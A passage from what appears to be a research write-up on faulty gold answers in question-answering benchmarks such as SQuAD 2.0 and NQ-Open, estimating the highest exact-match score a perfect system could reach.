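The faults accounted for most of the models' apparent mistakes. The models averaged 56.2 errors on the 250 original SQuAD 2.0 questions, even though a language model had already accepted answers that meant the same as the gold answer. They averaged 9.9 errors on the 164 questions that remained after the corrections, so the error rate fell from about 22% to 6%.

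Ho and colleagues found a similar rate of faults. They dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled (19.5%) because the gold answer was incorrect. The other audit found only 2% of gold answers wrong, but its total fault rates were close to 19.5%, so the two groups probably drew the line between a bad question and a wrong answer differently. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports similar problems in another Wikipedia-based test, whose questions have lists of answers. Some answers were missing, and others were not supported by the Wikipedia page, so the paper scores its systems on a corrected version.

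Vendrow and colleagues did not check Natural Questions. The closest figure for NQ-Open comes from EVOUNA, which excludes 590 of the 3,610 test questions (16%) because their answers change over time or their gold answers were clearly faulty, but still contains some other factual errors. In the original expert check of Natural Questions, 16% of short answers were wrong, but each of those answers came from a single annotator, so the rate does not carry over directly to NQ-Open's combined answer lists.

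### The highest score a perfect system could expect

These studies can be used to estimate what a system would score on exact match if all its answers were correct. The estimate is the share of human-approved answers that also match the gold list.

| Source | Systems | Share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues | FiD, after the removal of faulty questions | 86% |
| Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues | eight systems, definitely correct answers | 76–85% |
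| Kamalloo and colleagues | ten systems trained on NQ-Open | 69–78% |
| Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues | eight systems, at least possibly correct answers | 58–71% |
| Feng and colleagues | two language models, three datasets | 58% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT with 64 examples | 45% |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | InstructGPT without examples | 18% |

A perfect system that answers in the dataset's short style could therefore score roughly 70% to 85% on NQ-Open, depending on how strictly people judge the answers. If it wrote full sentences instead, it could score below 20%.

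The true limit may be lower, because these figures come from questions that existing systems could answer. The remaining questions probably include a larger share that are ambiguous or have faulty gold answers. The limit could also be higher for a system that has learned which of several correct answers annotators tend to record.

The best small search agent from *Search-R1* scored 48.0 on exact match. If exact match marks its correct answers wrong at the same rate as it does for the systems trained on NQ-Open, people would accept between 56% and 69% of its answers.
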